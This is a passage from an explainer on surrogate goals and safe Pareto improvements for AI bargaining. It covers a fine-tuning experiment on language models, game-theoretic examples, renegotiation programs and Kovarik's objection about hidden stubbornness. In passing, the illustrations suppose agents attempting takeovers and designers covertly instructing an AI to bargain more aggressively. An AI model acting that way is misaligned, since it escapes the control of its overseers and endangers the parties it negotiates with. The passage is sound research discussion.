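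Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also barely changed responses to default threats or scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Claude 3 Opus scored much worse on these tests with the simple prompt, apparently because it refused to answer more often, but the prompt did not affect the scores of GPT-4, a similarly capable model.

The team did its fine-tuning in April 2024, and all three models are several generations behind the current ones, so their error rates are weak evidence of what a newer model would do. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes two newer projects, but neither repeats the surrogate-goal experiment. One evaluates whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, and the other is an unfinished benchmark of how well models understand and reason about them. Anthony DiGiovanni, who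 leads the evaluation work, has written a guide to it (*Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, 2026). The Center's staff also report, from their own use, that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. That is a reason not to assume that a newer model would work out for itself how to respond to a surrogate threat.

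The experiment tested only the target's side, with no threatener choosing between burning money and spreading rumors, so nobody observed a threat being deflected. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later work could directly measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. The experiment also limited the target to giving in or refusing. A real target can often do more, such as running advertisements to counter a smear campaign, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

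Every threat in the data set was a message that named the demand, the harm and usually the price, and the scenario's author had already written the default threat that it stood for. The detection query checks whether a text contains a coercive threat to burn money and whether the money belongs to the threatener. A lone AI facing an acausal threat would have no text to check. It would have to infer the threatener, the demand and the harm itself. The reasoning that led it to a surrogate threat would also reveal that the harm was fake, which the three separate conversations were meant to hide.

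## Safe Pareto improvements: making conflict cheaper without changing the demands

Bob's platinum sphere left both him and Alice better off, however often he gave in to her. Oesterheld later published a more formal and general version of the idea, the safe Pareto improvement (SPI). A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained.

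*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of Chicken to explain why an ordinary Pareto improvement may not be enough. Two drivers race toward each other, and each wants to drive straight while the other swerves. They could sign a binding agreement to decide by coin toss who swerves. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will sign, and a driver who is less sure has a reason to pretend to be confident. An SPI is meant to work even if the players disagree about what would otherwise have happened.

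To define it exactly, let a program be a policy that determines what an agent does and may depend on the other agent's program. Write p = (p₁, p₂) for the programs of two agents, Uᵢ(p) for agent i's payoff when they follow them, and P for a set of such pairs. A transformation f, which turns each pair p into another pair f(p), is an SPI on P if

Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p in P.

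*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) also requires that some agent do strictly better for at least one p, which rules out a transformation that changes nothing. In this version, each agent transforms its own program, so f(p) = (f₁(p₁), f₂(p₂)).

The agents choose f while they are still unsure which p they would have used, and they don't need to agree on what split is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees a further advantage in SPIs that leave each side's demands unchanged, as the surrogate goal does, because higher demands would make conflict more likely and lower ones would make an agent easier to exploit.

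### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced SPIs with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Geologists have found oil in the desert between them. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Aliceland chooses the row, Bobbesia chooses the column, and Aliceland's payoff comes first:

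| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert and both have armies, they fight a devastating war. Without armies, they can make the same demands and each get a payoff of 1. But each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, because an armed country will invade an unarmed neighbor.

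The two parliaments leave the decision to delegates whose judgment they trust more than their own. By default, they tell the delegates to play the game as well as they can. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the delegates play a game G, and let u give the countries' payoffs. A changed game G′ is an SPI on G if u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty. Oesterheld and Conitzer require certainty because they assume that the parliaments can't or won't assign probabilities to what their delegates will do.

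Suppose both parliaments now tell their delegates not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of demands without armies as if it were worth −3 to each country.

| Delegates' choices | Payoffs in the new instructions | Real payoffs without armies | Real payoffs of the same choices with armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
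| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

To show that this is an SPI, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the delegates. First, delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. So the original game reduces to its top left quarter, where both countries have armies. Second, delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if you can turn one into the other by relabeling the choices, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number, and adding a constant. The new instructions reproduce the top left quarter exactly, so the delegates will demand the desert in the new game whenever they would have demanded it in the old one. Each country gains 4 if there would have been a war, and nothing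 changes otherwise.

How much the SPI helps depends on how the delegates play. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out 1 time in 16, and the SPI raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. If both delegates were certain to demand the desert, the SPI would raise each country's expected payoff by 4.

The false payoff of −3 is necessary. If the parliaments only banned armies, demanding would be better than refraining whatever the other side did, so both delegates would always demand and each country would get 1. That is worse for a country whose delegate would otherwise have won the desert and earned 2.

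Each country's instruction also has to depend on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could send an army and get 5. Each delegate could instead carry the instruction "if the other side's program is analogous to this one, play the new game; otherwise demand with an army". A country that deviates then faces an army and gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that an SPI can be an equilibrium between such programs if the default gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. This doesn't show that the parliaments would choose the SPI, since many other agreements are equilibria too.

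The assumption about equal structure is the more doubtful one. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the two assumptions are consistent by imagining delegates who look up every game in a shared catalog, which has one entry for each structure. Real negotiators also respond to labels and context. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's focal points, which are solutions that stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game. But in their own example, the delegates could easily notice that one clash kills people and the other doesn't. Because of the same worry, Oesterheld and colleagues split their three-step procedure for language models into separate conversations.

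The assumption about inferior options can fail too, if the delegates can make further commitments of their own or play the game repeatedly.

### A surrogate goal as a one-sided SPI

In the Demand Game, both sides change what their delegates want, which the Center on Long-Term Risk compares to both parties adopting a surrogate goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer also define unilateral SPIs, in which only one player's options or goals change.

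In one example, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects. Player 1's robot can steal from a shared resource, and player 2's robot can guard it. By default, one steals and the other guards. Player 1 can forbid its robot to steal and tell it to value each combination of projects as if it were stealing. Player 2's robot then has no reason to guard the resource, and its payoffs all rise by the same amount, so the robots face the same strategic choice between projects. Depending on which projects they choose, the payoffs change from (2, 4) to (3, 5), from (1, 1) to (3, 2) or (2, 2), or from (4, 2) to (5, 3). Both players gain in every case, even though player 2 only responds sensibly to player 1's change.

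Bob's sphere works in the same way. If he gives in with probability q, threatening the sphere instead of his life leaves Alice better off by 0.1(1 − q) on average, and leaves Bob better off by 40(1 − q) by his original values. Both gains are at least zero for every q.

The Center on Long-Term Risk nevertheless calls a surrogate goal only approximately an SPI, because the small discount that gets Alice to switch can also make her slightly more demanding. The discount can even lead her to make a threat when she otherwise wouldn't have made one. If Bob gives in 28.3% of the time, for example, the death threat is not quite worth making but the sphere threat is, so the surrogate goal leaves him about 2.8 worse off. The range of such cases shrinks as the discount does.

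Even though only player 1 can make commitments, it may have reason to choose one that also leaves player 2 better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that player 1 could often commit its robot to the project it likes best and let player 2 adapt. But they point out that other players may already be committed to resisting such tricks, as many people are by their sense of fairness and desire for revenge, or may want a reputation for resisting coercion. Players have no similar reason to resist a change that leaves them better off.

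### Token games

To rely on an instruction like Aliceland's, Bobbesia has to verify that Aliceland's delegate has the altered goals. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) think such verification is not achievable when the people who decide are the ones with a stake in the outcome. They propose commitments that an observer can check afterward from the players' actions.

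One way to do this is to play a token game, in which the players write their choices on pieces of paper and reveal them simultaneously. The choices have no effect in themselves, but the players have agreed in advance what they will do in the real game for each combination of choices. Everybody can keep their own goals and play for themselves.

Their example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can do so by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Claiming the whole seaway is always a mistake, because a country that does it alone provokes international outrage, so by default both claim only the disputed part. If both make announcements, they share control and each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10.

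But if both countries claimed the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1. That total of 7 is the highest in the game, and a token game lets them use it:

| Choices on paper | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | What the countries then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Joint control 20% of the time; otherwise (8, −1) or (−1, 8) with equal chances |
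| One sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | (8, −1) two thirds of the time, (−1, 8) one third |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Joint control or war, with equal chances |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2, so the token game has the same structure as the default. (The paper gives −5.5 for two navies, but its formula gives −4.) No single agreement could have persuaded two countries that each expected to get 5, since their payoffs can total at most 7.

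In this token game, a clash still leads to war half the time. In the Demand Game, the delegates eliminated war completely, but a token game can't. The players of a token game respond to their real payoffs, so those payoffs must keep the original game's structure. Any rule of the form m·v + b that improves on the Demand Game must leave the payoffs 2 and 0 unchanged, because the desert already yields as much as it can when only one country demands it. Only m = 1 and b = 0 does that, and it leaves war at −3.

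In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend token games by letting players burn utility, pay each other, or make contracts with outsiders. Burning utility is surprisingly helpful, because keeping the payoffs in proportion sometimes requires giving a player less than is available. But with two players, it can't produce a same-structure SPI if the default game has two or more Pareto-optimal payoff pairs once players drop their inferior options. It therefore can't produce one for the Demand Game, which has three such pairs.

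Their example of payments is a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede, for payoffs of 8 and 0. Player 2 would never concede by default, since swerving is always better. When the chosen tokens stand for player 1 daring and player 2 swerving, player 2 concedes instead and player 1 pays 3 to player 2, so the players get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Payments don't help in the Demand Game either, because every outcome but war already has the maximum total payoff.

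A contract with an outsider can make both countries better off without changing the strategic structure of the game. Suppose an outsider thinks both countries will demand the desert 1 time in 16. The countries agree that, if both write "demand", they will settle peacefully for 1 each and then pay the outsider 4 each, which leaves them as badly off as a war would have. The outsider expects to receive 0.5 on average and pays each country 0.25 in advance for the contract. Every outcome is now 0.25 better for both countries, the strategic structure is unchanged, and they never fight. Only the outsider has to estimate how often the countries would clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such contracts allow an SPI in essentially every game whose total payoff isn't constant.

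They also compared these methods on randomly generated games. The new methods, especially payments, produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods did, and the SPIs were larger. Real conflicts don't have random payoffs, so these results are better evidence about how the methods compare than about how often any of them would work.

Token games need players who can exchange messages and hold each other to a contract, so they are of little use to an AI whose counterpart is out of causal reach. An agent that responds to another's program might not need to exchange messages, since it could predict the program instead of receiving it.

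### Renegotiation after incompatible demands

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two agents, A and B, negotiating over a successor AI's values. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. They submit their bargaining programs simultaneously to a central server. A's program demands a 50% share of the successor's values whatever happens. B's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off.

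A renegotiation program adds a fallback to whatever program an agent would otherwise have used. In the version that DiGiovanni and colleagues set out, it runs as follows:

1. Check whether the other side's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, follow the original program.
2. If it is, work out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs.
3. Look up the outcome that each side proposes in place of that one. A proposal must leave both sides at least as well off.
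4. If the proposals are the same, carry them out. Otherwise, do what the original programs would have done.

Suppose A and B both propose that, if their demands clash, they will attempt their takeovers without any doomsday device. A still demands 50% and B 80%, so they still fail to agree, but the resulting conflict is much less destructive. If only one of them has a renegotiation program, the device goes off as before.

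As other fallbacks, two parties heading for war over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as it would have in the war, or they could honor the result of a simulated war. The Center mentions single combat as an imperfect historical precedent.

### Why each agent would want to join

If everyone renegotiates, everyone is at least as well off, but it doesn't follow that each agent would choose to. DiGiovanni and colleagues look at this choice from one agent's side. They assume only that each agent picks the program that is best given its own beliefs, which may be wrong about what the others will do.

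Suppose A is deciding whether to add a fallback to its demand for 50%. If B doesn't renegotiate, A's program behaves as it would have without the fallback. If B renegotiates but proposes something different, both sides act on their original programs. If their proposals match, A does at least as well as before. So A can't lose by adding the fallback, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an agent in this position will add it.

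This argument depends on B not treating A worse for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents are certain of this. They argue that when a counterpart doesn't renegotiate, a renegotiation program acts exactly as the original program would have, so the counterpart has no reason to respond differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that bargaining harder against agents willing to renegotiate is self-defeating if A withdraws the fallback from anyone who does so.

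One objection is that B may deliberately use only coarse information about A, for fear that responding to the details would make it exploitable. It might have a rule such as "demand 80% from agents that renegotiate and 50% from everybody else". A's willingness to renegotiate would then turn a deal into a conflict. How common such rules would be is unclear and could depend on how early agents come to expect each other to use SPIs.

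The agents must also commit simultaneously, or at least without influencing each other. An agent that moves first can announce its commitment to try to shape the response. In unpublished work, the Center has found that the core argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but says this needs more careful checking.

Finally, each agent has to be able to verify what the other's program would have done in other circumstances. A needs to know that B would still have demanded 80% if A hadn't joined, a condition the Center calls participation independence. In a program game, A can check this by reading B's code. The check would be much harder for real agents, and the Center is looking into whether a surrogate goal could make it unnecessary. If B handed all of its bargaining to an AI with a surrogate goal, A might only have to verify the goal.

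### When agents insist on different improvements

A and B might both want a fallback but disagree about which one. A may propose splitting the successor's values equally if their demands clash, and B may propose 80% for itself and 20% for A. Their proposals don't match, so the doomsday device goes off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It could recreate the bargaining problem that SPIs were supposed to solve.

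DiGiovanni and colleagues let each agent propose a set of acceptable fallbacks instead of one. If the sets overlap, a rule both sides have agreed on selects an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for everybody. Choosing the rule doesn't create another bargaining problem, because an agent can adjust its set to get the same result under any rule.

Their main result identifies which outcomes each agent can safely include in its set of fallbacks. Suppose control of the successor is worth 100 in total, an agent that concedes everything gets 0, and each side loses 1,000 if the doomsday device goes off. A can safely offer every fallback in which B gets 0 and A gets anything from 0 to 100. B can likewise offer every fallback in which A gets 0 and B gets anything from 0 to 100. The two sets always share the outcome in which both get 0, so the agents can fall back to it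 without having agreed on anything else.

Offering the fallback point doesn't weaken an agent's position, because that point is as bad for each agent as conceding everything would be. If A offered B a fallback worth 20, B could refuse a deal worth 10 and collect the 20 instead. With a fallback worth 0, B gains nothing by holding out for it. If both agents make the offer, neither ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded.

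DiGiovanni and colleagues call this floor the Pareto meet minimum. It is the lowest payoff each player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting another. In their scheduling example, two assistants are arranging a meeting for principals who prefer different slots. Each preferred slot is worth 3 to the principal who prefers it and 1 to the other, a third slot is worth 1 to both, and failing to meet is worth 0. The floor is 1 each rather than 0, so assistants that clash over the preferred slots fall back to the third.

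An agent has to choose its set in response to the other side's. Suppose against some unusual B, A would have got 30 and B −20. If A always offered the floor, the rule might select it, and A would lose 30. A should therefore add only outcomes that are at least as good for itself as what it would otherwise get. It can't know what it would otherwise get without reading B's program.

The guarantee covers only the floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents with certain beliefs would have no reason to accept a better deal, even when one is available. In the example, A and B avoid losing 1,000 each but may still waste the whole 100.

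The published version also has a flaw. It offers the fallback to any counterpart with the right kind of program, including one that has narrowed its own set of acceptable fallbacks to get a better deal. Such a counterpart risks little by bargaining harder, because the fallback still protects it if bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

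DiGiovanni and colleagues note that Oesterheld and Conitzer sketched a simpler answer, which is to accept whatever SPI the other side demands as long as no further safe improvement is possible. This concedes more to a stubborn counterpart. It makes most sense when almost any SPI would be a huge improvement, for example if the alternative is a doomsday device.

### Better than the default, but not better than every alternative

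Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. An SPI on a set P guarantees that f(p) is at least as good as p for every p in P, but not that it is at least as good as some other program p′. An agent that is free to choose p′ may have no reason to care that f(p) is better than p.

In the Demand Game, P contains every way the delegates might play the original game. Suppose Bobbesia expects its delegate to back down. The SPI would then give it 0, as the default would, while a treaty to share the desert would give it 1. Aliceland may think it would do best by publicly ordering its delegate to demand the desert whatever happens. Neither country objects to replacing the default with the SPI, but each can still prefer another option.

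One response is to find a transformation that is an SPI on any set of programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do this with renegotiation. An agent can use whatever program it likes best, even a very aggressive one, as the original program inside a renegotiation program. Aliceland could keep its order to demand the desert and add a fallback in case Bobbesia does the same, so it would no longer have to choose between the SPI and its favorite alternative. Oesterheld has instead suggested adopting the surrogate goal first and making all other bargaining decisions afterward.

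Renegotiation works only if neither country takes a harder line because the other has a fallback. If Bobbesia would back down when Aliceland's order has no fallback but stand firm when it has one, Aliceland does better without one. Once both countries reason this way, they return to the default and its risk of war.

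## Whether the AI would resist more once threats are harmless

Surrogate goals and SPIs rely on the target bargaining as it would have without them. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Vojtech Kovarik argued that this is a demanding assumption. If Bob knows that refusing Alice will lead to nothing worse than a platinum sphere, he has a reason to refuse more often. If Alice expects this, she has a reason to keep threatening his life.

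Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions guarantee that delegates play the altered game as they would have played the original one, but not that the delegates, or the people who send them, would have had the same policy if nobody had ever thought of SPIs. Kovarik illustrates the missing assumption with a fairy tale. Two parties have already sent out their delegates and can no longer influence them. A fairy whose existence nobody suspected then offers a contract that will replace some of the bad outcomes with better ones. Both parties should obviously sign.

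Without the fairy, people know about the contract in advance and can prepare for it. A country could send a more stubborn delegate, or tell its AI to be more aggressive and leave no trace of the instruction. It could also come to favor tough negotiators over the years without intending to, because toughness no longer seems to do much harm. And if countries copy whatever worked for others, stubbornness can spread without anybody choosing it.

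### The caravan and the bandits

Kovarik's example is a caravan whose goods will earn it $10. The caravan spends $1 on food, and so do any bandits who ambush it. Bandits who leave it alone can forage instead. If armed bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, the scuffle ruins $2 worth of goods and the two sides split the rest, so each ends up with $3 after paying for food. If it resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures people on both sides, which Kovarik scores as −2 each.

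Now suppose the bandits can also come unarmed, and the caravan has promised to respond to them as it would to armed bandits. If it gives in, each side gets 4. If it resists, it keeps everything, and the bandits have only wasted their food. With the caravan's payoff first, the game is:

| | Armed ambush | Unarmed ambush | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 9, 0 |
| **Resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 | 9, 0 |

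Kovarik assumes that by default the bandits come armed and the caravan gives in. If the caravan resists with some fixed probability p, the bandits expect 3 − 5p from an armed ambush and 4 − 5p from an unarmed one. Going unarmed gains them 1 whatever p is, and the caravan gains too, so it looks like an SPI.

But the merchant who sends the caravan can change p. Suppose 95% of bandits now come unarmed. A caravan that always gives in gets 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 3 = 3.95 on average, and one that always resists gets 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 2 = 8.45. Resisting is better whenever more than half of the bandits are unarmed, so the merchant tells the caravan to resist.

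The bandits don't gain by rearming, because the caravan has promised to treat everyone alike, and an armed ambush on a caravan that resists loses them 2 instead of 1. If the bandits have to ambush somebody, the only equilibrium is that they come unarmed and the caravan resists. The caravan's payoff has risen from 3 to 9, but the bandits' has fallen from 3 to −1, even though the change should have left everybody at least as well off.

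Few people will feel sorry for the bandits. If they can take up farming for a payoff of 1, they will, and the caravan will travel in peace. In response, Kovarik replaces the bandits with rangers, who take the same cut but also keep the forest clear of monsters. Without rangers, a caravan that sets out gets −1, so the merchant keeps it at home. The merchant then gets 0 and the rangers get 1 from farming, whereas each side got 3 before harmless weapons became an option.

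The result depends on what the bandits can predict and what they can prove to the caravan. If they can prove beforehand that they will come armed, they should arm themselves, because the caravan will then give in and they will get a payoff of 3. They do better unarmed only if the caravan resists less than 20% of the time. In a long series of ambushes, they could discourage resistance by rearming whenever the caravan resisted.

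Oesterheld replied that he and the others who had worked on surrogate goals already knew about this problem. He agreed it would be bad if someone who planned to hand their resources to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years made different decisions until then because of that plan. But he thought it was easy to find cases where this doesn't happen, such as an agent that changes its own goals immediately and so makes all its later decisions with the new goals.

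Two people in a dispute could also hire lawyers and sign a contract that pays each lawyer according to their side's payoff in the altered game, where a clash still counts as a disaster. Even if the lawyers know the disaster is fake, they lose money in every clash, so a lawyer has no reason to agree if their client asks them never to give in.

The client can still choose a tougher lawyer at the outset. Oesterheld doubted that clients could easily tell how tough a lawyer was. Kovarik suspected that people are better at judging this than they realize, though he acknowledged that the arrangement might work for one-off events, where competition has had less chance to favor toughness.

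In the Demand Game, the dispute over the oil in the desert, both parliaments face this temptation. If each sends a delegate who always demands the desert, the result is the same as if they had only banned armies. The SPI still prevents the war, but a country that would otherwise have won the desert is worse off. The SPI is more fragile with threats like the bandits', because only one side gains by toughening up, and the other side can go back to its weapons.

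### What extra refusals do to a surrogate goal

Bob and Alice are in the same position as the caravan and the bandits. In the earlier example, Bob gives in to 60% of threats, and Alice expects 4.4 from threatening his life and 4.44 from threatening the sphere. Once she threatens only the sphere, Bob's only losses by his original values are the payments. Every time he refuses, he saves 10 and loses nothing he originally cared about. Suppose he therefore starts giving in only 20% of the time:

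| How often Bob gives in | Alice's gain from a sphere threat | Alice's gain from a death threat | Her best choice | Bob's expected loss, by U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to both threats | 4.44 | 4.4 | Threaten the sphere | 6 |
| 20% to sphere threats, 60% to death threats | −1.12 | 4.4 | Threaten his life | 22 |
| 20% to both threats | −1.12 | −1.2 | Make no threat | 0 |

If Bob becomes stubborn only about spheres, Alice loses 1.12 on each sphere threat and goes back to threatening his life. He then loses 22, as if he had never adopted the goal. To keep her at 4.4, he has to give in to sphere threats at least 59.7% of the time. Refusing more often within that limit saves him at most about 0.03 per threat, and going past it loses him the whole benefit. So if Alice can tell how often he gives in to each threat, he has a good reason not to become stubborn about spheres alone.

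Bob would be more tempted to become stubborn about both threats, as the caravan did. This doesn't violate concession equivalence, because he still treats the two threats alike. If Alice knows his policy, she has no reason to threaten him. But the policy is no longer an SPI, because Alice now gets nothing instead of 4.4. If she is slow to notice and keeps making threats and carrying them out, Bob loses only 2 each time she threatens the sphere, but 34 each time she threatens his life, which is more than the 22 he lost before he had a surrogate goal.

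In Baumann's terms, the change is now threatener-hostile, and he warns that threateners may punish hostile changes by attacking the original goal. Even if Alice doesn't want to punish anyone, she can ignore the spheres if people with surrogate goals tend to become stubborn, and make it clear that she will only ever threaten lives, just as the bandits did better by showing their weapons. Whether Bob should refuse her anyway is a separate question, which he would also face without a sphere.

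Only somebody who still has Bob's original values wants him to refuse more. Once he minds the sphere as much as death, giving in 20% of the time instead of 60% raises his expected loss from sphere threats from 22 to 34 by his new values. So Bob would be tempted to refuse more only before he changes his values. An AI's designers would be tempted to make it refuse more, because they know that the sphere doesn't matter and can still adjust how the AI bargains. The order in which an AI makes its decisions therefore matters.

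It also counts against Baumann's dormant surrogate goal. Until somebody threatens him, a Bob with a dormant goal makes every decision about how stubborn to be as someone who doesn't care about spheres.

An updateless agent is in a similar position, because it never changes its values. Baumann expects it to act as if it had the surrogate goal whenever that is the best policy by its original values. The agent always knows that the sphere is harmless, and it gives in 60% of the time only if it concludes that threateners would otherwise go back to the real threat. If it comes to believe that they wouldn't, its values allow it to refuse.

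### Two promises the target could make

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, didn't think Kovarik had found an objection. He agreed that SPIs work in some settings and fail in others, but said the same is true of one-boxing, the choice that evidential decision theory favors in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the agent's choice. He also had a very different setting in mind. He had seen people propose surrogate goals for a single AI that has an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, pursues humanity's values, and may have to coordinate acausally with other civilizations in the multiverse.

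Shah also questioned the caravan story, arguing that a caravan could build a reputation for accepting harmless threats, so that bandits would bring toy guns to it and real guns to everyone else. It would then do better than its competitors, as long as the bandits didn't ambush it much more often. Kovarik answered that a caravan chooses separately whether to accept harmless threats and how often to resist. The bandits may know that it accepts harmless threats, but they can't tell whether it resists more often than it would have if nobody had invented such threats.

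Kovarik and Shah eventually found that they had been discussing different commitments. Kovarik's caravan commits to responding the same way to armed and unarmed bandits. Shah's caravan commits to working out the right policy for a world where all bandits are armed, then following that policy even when the bandits are unarmed.

A merchant who promises that the caravan will respond to armed and unarmed bandits in the same way can still tell it to resist everyone, but doing so would break a promise to keep the caravan's old policy. Similarly, Bob could give in to 20% of all threats and still treat both kinds alike, but he would not be keeping his old policy if he would have given in 60% of the time in a world without spheres. Shah thought bandits should come unarmed only if the caravan has promised to keep its old policy, since otherwise they end up worse off than if they had come armed. Kovarik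 agreed with all of this.

His remaining objection was that he could see how to promise to answer harmless and real threats alike, but had no idea how to promise to answer as one would have in a world without harmless threats. Once harmless threats are in use, that world seems very remote. History would have had to go differently, and it might not even be clear who "you" would be in it.

The caravan's payoffs don't determine its old policy. If all ambushes are armed, the caravan always gives in in one equilibrium, but in others it resists at least 60% of the time and the bandits stay away. A merchant whose caravan has started to resist can therefore claim that it would have resisted anyway. Nobody can check this by watching the caravan, because the world where all ambushes are armed never happened.

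Kovarik nevertheless agreed that the promise to keep the old policy is more realistic for an AI with an overwhelming advantage. He had thought it plausible that outsiders couldn't detect a change of policy, at least where humans were involved. He also accepted Shah's point that humans and their institutions have trouble making credible commitments. For example, if a head of state threatens a suicidal war and seems stubborn enough to start it, a coup may remove them first.

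A lone AI would have fewer of these problems. No competitor within reach could drive it out of business for bargaining too gently, and it has no colleagues who could overthrow it. It could also fix its policy once instead of repeatedly sending out new delegates. But its designers would still be tempted to make it bargain harder if they know about surrogate goals and can still influence how it bargains.

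The AI might also be able to work out roughly what its old policy was. It could keep a copy of itself from before it had a surrogate goal and ask the copy how it would respond to a threat, much as Oesterheld and colleagues used an unmodified model as the baseline in their experiment. The copy would be a reliable guide only if it didn't expect most threats to be harmless. A copy that had read about surrogate goals and expected to adopt one might already resist threats more than it would have if surrogate goals didn't exist.

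Kovarik kept one doubt, which he credited to Oesterheld. An AI capable enough to make this kind of promise might also come up with SPIs, or something like them, by itself, which would make working on the problem now less valuable. This possibility doesn't make the promise any harder for the AI to keep.

### Participation independence and foreknowledge independence

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since tried to define what a counterpart should insist on before it joins an SPI. An SPI that leaves demands alone can still tempt an agent to start from higher ones, just as people with insurance may take more risks. The Center has two candidate conditions:

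- An agent has *participation independence* if its demands are the same as if its counterpart had not joined the SPI.
- It has *foreknowledge independence* if its demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not join.

In the Center's working definitions, both conditions require that the SPI itself doesn't alter the demands in the agent's original program. Both also depend on which program the agent would have chosen in a different situation. For participation independence, that situation is one where the counterpart actually uses its original program without the SPI, and for foreknowledge independence, it is one where the agent believes the counterpart will do so.

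The Center gives an example of an agent with only participation independence. The agent demands 60% of a contested resource whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded 50% if it had known that the counterpart wouldn't. It asks for more because it expects any conflict to do little harm. If the counterpart demands 50% and has no fallback, the demands add up to 110% and the two end up in a real conflict. Had the agent known, they would have reached a deal.

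Kovarik's caravan is another example. It resists armed and unarmed bandits alike, so its response doesn't depend on whether the bandits in front of it have joined. But if it had known beforehand that they would come armed, it would have given in and got 3 instead of −2. Foreknowledge independence is close to the promise Shah had in mind. The Center cites Kovarik's objection, Oesterheld's remark about the next 20 years, and Baumann's threatener-neutrality as sources for the idea.

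The argument for requiring only participation independence is that if an agent will demand 60% whatever its counterpart does, joining an SPI can't worsen the counterpart's bargaining position and makes any conflict less damaging. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting, agents choose their renegotiation programs independently and keep their original demands, so participation independence holds automatically. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, this property is enough to make each agent want an SPI.

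That result compares joining with not joining, given what the other agent is going to do, rather than a world with SPIs and a world without them. For example, once the caravan is sure to resist, each bandit is right to come unarmed, but all the bandits would have been better off if nobody had thought of coming unarmed. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the players take part in the game, and leave relaxing this assumption to later work, but in the caravan game the bandits respond to harmless weapons by becoming farmers instead.

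The Center says the precise argument for foreknowledge independence is unclear, though some SPI researchers consider the condition important. One attraction is that it limits the damage if other agents don't use SPIs. If developers give their AI an SPI but keep its demands what they would be without one, they don't make conflict with those agents more likely. An AI that demands 60% because it expects a fallback doesn't have this protection.

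A counterpart might also insist on foreknowledge independence because its willingness to join could raise the agent's demand. Suppose the agent demands 60% of a resource from counterparts it expects to join and 50% from those it expects to refuse, and the counterpart always demands 50%. If the fallback is worth nothing to either side, a counterpart that the agent expects to join gets nothing, because the two demands exceed the whole resource. One that the agent correctly expects to refuse gets half. The counterpart should therefore refuse if the agent can tell that it will.

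If the agent can tell perfectly whether its counterpart has joined, however, the two conditions are equivalent. Had the counterpart not joined, the agent would have known and demanded 50%, so demanding 60% from a counterpart that joins violates participation independence as well. The conditions differ only when the agent's expectations about its counterpart can be wrong, as they were with the 110% demands. A lone AI can't observe who is threatening it or whether they would accept a surrogate, so it has to set its policy by guessing about threateners in general. Those guesses could easily make it more stubborn, even if it treats every kind of threat alike.

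The Center calls its definitions provisional. It plans to look for concrete scenarios in which the choice between the two conditions matters, and to examine the arguments for foreknowledge independence more closely. The choice would affect how developers should build an AI with a surrogate goal, because foreknowledge independence may require them to plan more carefully which bargaining decisions to leave to the AI.

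## Whether deflection works on threateners the AI can never contact

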